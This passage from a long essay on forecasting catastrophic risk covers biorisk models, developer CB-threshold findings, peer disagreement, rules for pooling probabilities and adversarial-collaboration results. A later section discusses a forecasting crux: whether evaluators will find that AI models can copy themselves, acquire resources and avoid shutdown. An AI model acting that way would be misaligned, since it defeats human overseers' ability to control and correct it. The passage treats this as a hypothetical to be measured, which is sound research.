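| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the group most likely to try gains the least from AI. That group, people with doctorates in laboratory biology, accounts for about 70% of the risk at the baseline. It is small, but Righetti assumes its members are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. Many of them already have the skills, so their share of the risk falls to about a fifth in the AI scenario.

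Some of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that easier attacks would tempt more people. Righetti doubles the share of people without biology doctorates who try an attack. Without that doubling, Righetti's central values give a risk of roughly 0.6% a year in the AI scenario, about 40% lower than with it.

Willingness to try is also among the hardest factors to estimate. Past attempts to acquire such weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. If epidemic terrorism were as common as attempts to kill American presidents, the figure would be about 0.1. Some forecasters in the institute's survey gave figures as high as 100, which Righetti considered unreasonable. A tenfold error in this factor makes the final estimate wrong by a factor of ten. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet.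 ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This shows some interest, but not how many people would go through with an attack.

### Calculating the risk or asking for it directly

The institute's experts could give estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% without explaining how they reached them. Righetti's readers can identify an assumption they reject, change it and recalculate. New evidence can also change one factor without affecting the rest. For example, a laboratory trial with novices is evidence about whether people could make a virus, but not about whether they want to.

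A model can also show how the factors interact. If AI raises science graduates' rate of laboratory success to 10% and nothing else changes, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share of graduates willing to attack rises, to one in a million, the median stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. Someone who answers a single question about overall risk could easily miss this interaction.

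This approach has much the same disadvantages as Carlsmith's six premises. Errors multiply, and the result covers only the route being modeled. Terrorist groups, states and accidents would all add to the risk, so Righetti suggests treating the estimates as a lower bound for the total biological risk from AI.

The two methods give similar results, with increases from 0.15% to 1.0% and from 0.3% to 1.5%, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they are not independent. Righetti used the institute's survey to help estimate several factors. The institute also recommended the five superforecasters based on their answers to that survey, and all 11 reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures.

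The results also measure different things. Righetti's threshold of 10,000 deaths is a tenth of the institute's, but this matters little because almost all the epidemics in the model kill at least 100,000 people. It matters more that Righetti's estimate covers only lone attackers. If Righetti's baseline is right, lone attackers account for about half of the experts' 0.3%, which leaves only about 0.15% for all groups, states and laboratory accidents. Either Righetti's figure is somewhat high or the experts' figure is too low.

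Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0% are also close to the middle of very lopsided ranges, whose high values pull the average up. If the ranges are log-normal, the averages are about 0.35% and 2.6%. The second average is well above the experts' 1.5%, so the agreement between the two methods depends partly on whether a reader uses Righetti's middle values or the averages.

All of these estimates are for events far smaller than a catastrophe. If human-caused epidemics became rarer with size at the rate that Marani and colleagues found for natural ones, only about 1 in 600 of those with more than 100,000 deaths would kill more than 800 million people. Even a 1.5% annual risk for 78 years would then mean only about a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The XPT's medians for an engineered catastrophe by 2100 were 0.8% and 3%. To reach those figures, a forecaster has to believe that the annual risk will grow much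 further or that engineered epidemics are more likely than natural ones to become enormous. But Righetti observes that respondents to the 2025 survey thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the natural record implies.

### What developers found in 2026

AI companies test their models for biological risk before release, and by 2026 they had evidence about models much more capable than o3. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

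Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It found that the later Mythos 5.1 also had CB-1 capabilities and fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards.

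Outsiders have questioned how Anthropic tests for and defines CB-2, the upper threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the company's reliance on labour-intensive tests. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since the one Anthropic published with another model in May 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company's August 2026 report narrowed the definition of CB-2 to replacing scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz accepts that this is the main danger but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways AI could help create a new weapon.

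In Righetti's model, AI help with known weapons mainly makes epidemics more frequent. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but deaths per year would rise from 14,000 to 52,000. The upper threshold therefore seems to matter, because a catastrophe would require a very large epidemic and help with new weapons mainly makes epidemics larger.

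The CB-1 findings make the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% more plausible than it was in 2025, when the main evidence was a test score. But they are judgements about what a model could do without safeguards, and Anthropic does not convert them into a probability of attack. To use them in Righetti's model, a forecaster needs to know how many more people could succeed with the AI's help. "Meaningful" help could mean one more person in every hundred, or thirty more.

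## Whose estimate to trust and how to combine them

A reader who wants a single figure for the risk from AI or engineered pathogens has to choose one group's estimate or combine several. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two people with the same evidence and equal ability reach different conclusions. Philosophers are divided on how much the disagreement alone should change either person's mind.

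### Disagreement between equals

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who each work out every diner's share of a restaurant bill in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers because they have the same relevant evidence and are equally good at assessing it.

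Adam Elga turned this into a general rule, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before hearing the other person's answer, you estimate how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree. That probability is the weight you should give your own answer afterwards, and between peers it is one half. The rule still lets people dismiss absurd answers. If one friend announces a share larger than the whole bill, the other would have said in advance that anyone who gave such an answer had probably made a mistake.

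The main argument for giving both estimates equal weight is that favoring your own is circular. A friend who sticks to $43 because the sum looks right is using the disputed reasoning to show that it is sound. Someone who did this after every disagreement would become convinced that they were the more reliable of the two, without ever learning who had been right.

Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that equal weight ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 1%. Anna reads it correctly and says 1%, while Bob misreads it and says 19%. Equal weight moves both of them to 10%, though only Bob made a mistake. Or suppose the evidence supports 5%, and two careless peers say 30% and 50%. Equal weight implies that they can reach a reasonable estimate, 40%, just by averaging two unreasonable ones. Kelly's total evidence view counts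 both the original evidence and the fact that a competent person disagrees. On this view, Anna should move up a little from 1%, and Bob should move down a lot from 19%.

Defenders of equal weight reply that Anna can't use this advice, because Bob is just as sure that he read the evidence correctly. They can also say that their rule covers only how to respond to a disagreement, so it does not make 40% reasonable if both people started from bad estimates. Kelly accepts that the opinions of many peers can outweigh one person's own reading of the evidence, provided the peers reached those opinions independently.

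In practice, the two views differ most where the evidence is good. Giving equal weight to the XPT's two medians puts the chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at about 6%. A reader who follows Kelly would also look at the epidemic records and simulations, and might well reach a higher estimate than either group's. No such record exists for extinction from AI. Besides the forecasters' opinions, a reader has little to use except arguments like Carlsmith's, which many of the forecasters have already considered, so the two views lead to similar conclusions.

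### Whether the two groups are peers

In the XPT, AI experts knew more about how AI systems work, while superforecasters had more practice at turning arguments into probabilities. Participants shared their main arguments over four months of debate, but generalists could not gain years of technical experience in that time. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger saw reasons to trust each group. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though mostly over short periods in ordinary times. The experts deserve more weight if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it.

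Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too. Each side therefore thinks the other has poor judgement on the whole subject, and has no neutral reason to regard the other as a peer. The dispute about AI risk is similar, since participants with high estimates for AI also tended to have high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. If the two groups had regarded each other as peers and followed the equal weight view, their estimates should have converged, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially moved the other. This could be because they were stubborn or because each side had reasonable doubts about the other's judgement.

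To settle who has better judgement, the groups need a test that doesn't depend on the views in dispute. Forecasts of nearer events are the obvious candidate.

### The 38 questions with known answers

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved. Its analysis, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

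The two groups tied overall, but the results differed greatly by subject. On the four questions about AI, progress was faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
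| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because they expect more change in general and AI happened to change quickly.

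How strongly the AI results favour the experts depends on whether they count as four surprises or one. For each outcome, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, someone who initially trusted both groups equally could multiply the four ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four happened because AI models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

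More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Experts can also be very wrong about their own field. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

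These results are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the groups disagree even when they assume the same progress. When participants in the XPT's closing survey assumed that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

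Superforecasters have also largely caught up with experts on the speed of AI progress. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work, assuming it does so this century. The median answer was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' mistakes in 2022 are therefore a weaker reason to discount their current forecasts.

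The institute also checked whether the people with the best short-run accuracy gave higher or lower probabilities of disaster by 2100. It found no statistically significant correlation for any of the risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. With at most 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the data rule out a strong link between measured accuracy and worry, but not a link between worry and true forecasting skill, which 38 questions can measure only roughly. For example, if accuracy scores correlated at 0.5 with true skill, and true skill correlated at 0.3 with lower estimates, the expected correlation between accuracy scores and lower estimates would be just 0.15.

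The questions also did not test what matters most for catastrophe. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters could score well on those by expecting little change. The no-change algorithm would assign zero probability to an AI catastrophe until one happened.

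Some questions that resolve in 2030 should separate the groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Reasons to suspect each group

The organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Recruiting this way can change a group's estimate a great deal. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried, and that worried researchers are nine times as likely to volunteer for a study of catastrophe. Half of the volunteers will be very worried, although 90% of researchers are not. The volunteers could still be right, since some people work on a risk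 because they examined the case for it and found it convincing.

Karger described selection effects in the opposite direction too. The most worried experts may have turned down a 50-hour forecasting exercise to spend the time reducing the risk instead. Three superforecasters told Karger they were not taking part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may be more worried than most superforecasters. Karger worries less about selection among the experts because their figures resemble those in earlier expert surveys. This is only mildly reassuring, because people with strong views may have been more likely to answer those surveys as well.

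Superforecasters may have the opposite bias, because forecasting contests hardly penalise people who underestimate rare upheavals. Suppose that 5% of a contest's questions end in a dramatic change and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A forecaster who gives every change a 5% chance gets an average Brier penalty of 0.0475, and one who always says 1% gets 0.0491. The second forecaster understates the risk fivefold but scores only about 3% worse. With a little luck on other questions, both could qualify as superforecasters. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to AI progress, which is consistent with this bias, though their caution helped them on climate technology.

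The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This seems to favour low estimates, but if people with good judgement tended to give low estimates, the participants with the best short-run accuracy should have done so too, and they did not.

Worried people were also at a disadvantage in predicting others' forecasts if they assumed that others thought as they did. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%. Nobody could guess more than 0.38 percentage points too low, but a worried forecaster could guess 20 points too high. If errors are measured in percentage points, the worst predictors of others' forecasts will nearly all be worried people, even if they understand the risk as well as everyone else.

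These biases haven't been measured well enough to correct for, and none of them justifies ignoring either group. The experts deserve somewhat more weight on how fast AI will improve. On the chance of catastrophe, roughly equal weights are easier to defend than a strong preference for one side, unless a reader has examined the arguments and found one side's much better.

### Three ways to combine probabilities

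Equal weight still leaves open what kind of average to take. Researchers mostly choose between three pooling rules. For probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ:

- The median is the middle value, or halfway between the two middle values if n is even.
- The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.
- The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p). It then takes O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and turns the result back into a probability, O/(1 + O).

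When probabilities are moderate, the method of combining them makes little difference. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes a hypothetical adviser to the governor of Florida. The adviser's hurricane models give chances of 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is 25%, the arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 31%.

The choice of average matters much more when one of the estimates is tiny. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people sceptical of AI risk gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance, and concerned people gave it 20%. The arithmetic mean and the median, which are always the same for two numbers, are about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds is much lower. The odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, and the square root of their product (0.0003) is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of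 1.7%.

For two small probabilities, one R times the other, the arithmetic mean is larger than the geometric one by a factor of about

(1 + R)/(2√R).

The two XPT groups' median estimates for AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6, so the arithmetic mean of the two medians (7.1%) is close to the geometric mean (5.2%). Their medians for extinction from an engineered pathogen differ by a factor of 100, so the arithmetic mean (0.5%) is about five times the geometric mean (0.1%).

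### What each rule assumes

The median suits a large group in which most people are roughly right and a few are careless. It worked well on the XPT's resolved questions, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. It works badly when opinions fall into two camps. If 11 people say 0.12% and 12 say 20%, the median is 20%. If two of those 12 drop out, it falls to 0.12%. The result then depends mainly on how many people the organisers happened to recruit from each camp.

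The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of the forecasts is right and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive this from the ordinary rules of probability. If w is the chance that the first forecaster is right, the overall probability is

P = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂,

and w = ½ gives the simple mean. The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and cannot tell which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

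The case for the arithmetic mean is clearest when one forecast is extremely low. Suppose one mycologist says there is a 40% chance that a mushroom is deadly, and another says one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 39,000, which might seem low enough to risk eating the mushroom. The arithmetic mean is 20%, which is a better guide for anyone who thinks the first mycologist may well be right, because that person should not eat it.

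A drawback of the arithmetic mean is that it barely responds to the lower forecast. If the sceptics in the institute's study had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage of the geometric rule, which it calls logarithmic pooling. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 0.001% has made a much stronger claim, and a pooling rule should arguably reflect that.

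Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. Under Bayes' rule, the logarithm of a person's odds is the logarithm of their starting odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. If everyone started from the same odds, averaging the logarithms therefore averages how strong each person thinks the evidence is. This makes sense when everyone is judging the same evidence with some random error, and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

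Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric rule is exact when both forecasts rest on identical evidence. But two people who started from the same odds and read identical evidence correctly would give the same number, so any kind of average would give that number too. People who say 0.12% and 20% cannot meet all of those conditions. Even if they saw the same evidence, either at least one of them misread it or they started from different assumptions.

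*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which the geometric rule performed very well on real data. But researchers can test the rule only on questions that resolve, and few of those involve probabilities as small as the ones people give for extinction.

The geometric mean is also most fragile when probabilities are small. A single forecaster who answers 0% makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the others answer. If a question's wording affects skilled forecasters even a fraction as much as it affected the public in the XPT's survey, the geometric mean depends heavily on the digits they are least sure about. The arithmetic mean has a similar weakness with high estimates, since one person who answers 99% can dominate the average in a group of sceptics.

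### Counting the same evidence twice

All three rules give a result between the lowest and the highest forecast. That is too cautious if the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance to begin with, and two investigators each find independent evidence that raises it to 10%. Together they know more than either does alone, and the combined odds are

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π,

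where π is the starting probability. With π = 1%, this gives 55%. If both investigators have merely read the same article, the right answer is still 10%, and the formula has counted the article twice.

The formula is hard to use for AI because people disagree about the starting probability. For forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, it gives 0.03% if the starting probability is 50%, 2.9% if it is 1%, and 23% if it is 0.1%. The first result is lower than both forecasts, and the last is higher than both.

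Forecasts of AI catastrophe are far from independent. Karger recalled experts in the XPT saying they based their forecasts on Ord's book, and the background material for the AI questions listed both Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates. Someone who averages Ord, Carlsmith and the XPT's experts is therefore counting Ord and Carlsmith more than once. Averaging superforecasters who discuss the same arguments in the same online forums likewise counts those arguments more than once.

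Shared evidence makes a large panel less informative than it looks. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 experts are worth about as much as two independent ones, and no number of extra experts would make the panel worth more than two. Nobody has measured this correlation for extinction forecasts, because there are no outcomes from which to calculate the errors.

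AI forecasters don't solve the problem of whose estimate to trust. Alexander reports that the best of them are specialised systems built by start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, including published estimates of AI risk, so agreement between four models is probably much weaker evidence than agreement between four people who worked separately.

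Pooling estimates also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, so any average of the two would have been too low. Karger warned against assuming that the true risk of extinction lies between the two groups' figures.

### When to keep the estimates apart

Karger advises testing a decision against each group's estimate to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a safety rule is justified only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 0.05%. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are both above that, so the decision doesn't depend on who is right. If the threshold is 5% instead, the rule is justified only on the concerned group's estimate. The pooled figures also fall on either side of 5%, at 10% for the arithmetic mean and 1.7% for the geometric,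 so an official who reported only one of them would in effect decide on the rule by choosing a formula.

In that situation, it helps to ask how much trust in the concerned group would justify the rule. Expected deaths are proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so someone who thinks one group or the other is right should use the weighted arithmetic mean. That mean exceeds 5% if the concerned group has more than about a one-in-four chance of being right. It is easier to argue about whether that chance is plausible than about whether the risk is 1.7% or 10%.

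*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) weighs the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger that it makes biological catastrophes more likely, and treats the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) as the best available source on that danger. The results depend heavily on whose forecasts are used, and Clancy reports them separately for superforecasters and domain experts. Karger thought this was the most useful thing anyone could do with the numbers. A single pooled estimate would have hidden that the conclusion depends on an unresolved dispute.

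When forecasters break an estimate into steps, it is safer to calculate each forecaster's total and pool the totals than to pool each step separately. Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 90% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total of 0.9%. Another gives 20% and 50%, for a total of 10%. Averaging each step gives 55% and 25.5%, and multiplying those gives 14%, which is higher than either forecaster's total.

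Finally, a pooled figure hides how much new evidence could change the estimate. A group in which everyone says 10% and a group split evenly between 0.12% and 20% have about the same arithmetic mean. In the divided group, evidence showing which side was right would move the estimate to either 0.12% or 20%. A government facing such a split has more reason to fund research and to prefer measures it can reverse.

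## How far research moves an estimate

Since 2022, researchers have tried to settle disagreements about AI and pandemic risk through debate over existing arguments, new evidence, and a search for questions whose answers would change minds. Most of the estimates they recorded changed by far less than they differed from one another.

### Beliefs that a person expects to hold later

Someone who knows today that a study will make them more worried should already be more worried. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. The formula that linked the 0.3% and 1.5% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk survey expresses the same rule. The rule applies to people who expect to respond sensibly to what they learn. A person about to spend a year among very worried colleagues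 might predict that social influence will raise their own estimate, but that gives them no reason to raise it now.

A study can be worth paying for even if nobody can predict which way it will move the estimate. Suppose a disaster has a 4% chance of happening, and a precaution that would prevent it costs 5% of the damage. At 4%, the precaution is too expensive. A study is equally likely to move the estimate to 1% or 7%, so the expected estimate is still 4%. If the estimate moves to 7%, the government will take the precaution and save an average of 2% of the damage after paying for it. This happens half the time, so the study is worth up to 1% of the damage. If the study could only move the estimate to 3.5% or 4.5%, it would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would reject the precaution either way.

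The rule also limits how far people can expect to move. A sceptic who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The same sceptic can expect at most a 0.4% chance of ending up at 25%. A worried person who starts at 25% can consistently expect a much larger change. They could give themselves a 75% chance of falling to 0.1%, as long as the other results would make them almost certain of disaster. So when sceptics hardly move after a study, they may be stubborn, or they may have got the result they thought most likely.

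### Eight weeks of debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and a journal published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, so it left out the permanent dystopias that Ord includes.

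The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with specialists on AI risk.

| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
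|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly become more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. The project had no comparison group of people who followed the news without debating, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 25% to 20% came from the debate.

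Estimates can also move a lot without direct debate. Three of the XPT's four medians for extinction from pathogens fell about tenfold over four months, although the organisers had kept those questions out of the discussions. Williams reports that the estimates of a catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. The extinction figures moved by a far larger ratio than the AI figures did in eight weeks of organised argument, so the size of a shift is a poor measure of how much people have learned from each other.

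Small changes of mind may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that they had learned when each side's theory holds.

### Why the two groups disagreed

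Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations, the first being that the groups had misunderstood each other. They found moderate evidence against this. When asked to list the other side's best arguments, participants largely matched what that side had written. Both groups wrote, for instance, that it is very hard to kill everyone and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. But a reader commenting on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A person can also summarise an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing.

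The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree much more when they all assume the same event has happened. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. No single answer was likely to remove more than a small part of the disagreement. Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release. The organisers did not ask about combinations of events, which might have had a larger effect.

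Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted the XPT's superforecasters, and the concerned participants trusted five well-known researchers who work on preventing AI misalignment. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers think so differently that a change in their views might not be a reason to change one's own.

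There was much stronger evidence that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups also gave probabilities for a wide set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a very large fall in well-being.

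| When a bad outcome from AI first happens | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The two groups are almost equally worried about the next thousand years. This agreement depends on using a broad category of outcomes, and it does not extend to the worst outcomes this century. The concerned group's median probability that AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. They also disagreed when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

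The last hypothesis was that the groups differ in their broader worldviews. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and they started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others.

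This is plausible, but the only evidence is how participants explained their AI forecasts. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against one. So the concerned participants might be just as suspicious of long arguments about other subjects as the other participants are. The institute has suggested studying whether the difference persists in other debates.

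### What one answer is worth

The question most likely to bring the groups closer together was whether evaluators would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating outside a controlled environment. The evaluators could be METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project.

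The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said that it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Value of information is how much they should expect the answer to change that estimate, averaged over both possible answers. If the evaluators never reach the conclusion, the rule on expected beliefs requires the estimate to fall to

(0.1% − 1% × 1%) / 99% ≈ 0.091%.

So there is a 1% chance of a rise of 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of a fall of about 0.009 points. The expected change is

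0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.018 percentage points.

A finding that would multiply the sceptic's estimate by ten therefore has very little expected effect, because the sceptic thinks it so unlikely. Even if an infallible oracle told the sceptic whether the catastrophe would happen, the expected change would be only 0.2 points, because the answer would almost certainly be no. No answer could have a larger expected effect, and the crux's 0.018 points is about 9% of that maximum.

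Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured how much people should expect an answer to improve their logarithmic score. With the same inputs, the crux is worth about 1.8% as much as a perfect answer on that scale. The median among individual sceptics was 0.9%. The choice of scale affects the result, but on either scale the sceptics expect to remain sceptical after learning the answer.

The claim that this crux would close about 5% of the gap comes from one pair of participants, who started 22.7 percentage points apart. They were the median pair when Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

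| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If evaluators find the abilities, the two will be about 30 points apart, further than before. If not, they will be about 19 points apart. The organisers pooled the pair's probabilities that the abilities will be found into a single figure of 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start.

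That narrowing depends on whose probability is used. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using the concerned participant's 31.5%, because that participant's estimate must average out to what it is today and the sceptic's hardly moves. It shrinks by 1.8 points using the sceptic's 15%, because the sceptic expects the concerned participant's estimate to move slightly towards the sceptic's. A mediator halfway between them would predict the 5% narrowing.

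Evaluations up to late 2026 do not appear to have settled this crux. A negative answer isn't possible until the end of 2030, and a positive one requires all three abilities. The wording could also cause disputes. A system that keeps running on computers it has rented from several companies has, in a weak sense, avoided being switched off, but one that breaks into a guarded data centre to survive would be much more alarming.

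Other questions would leave people divided because they disagree about what the answer means. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. If that happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about AI and eight would become less worried. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

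### Finding better questions

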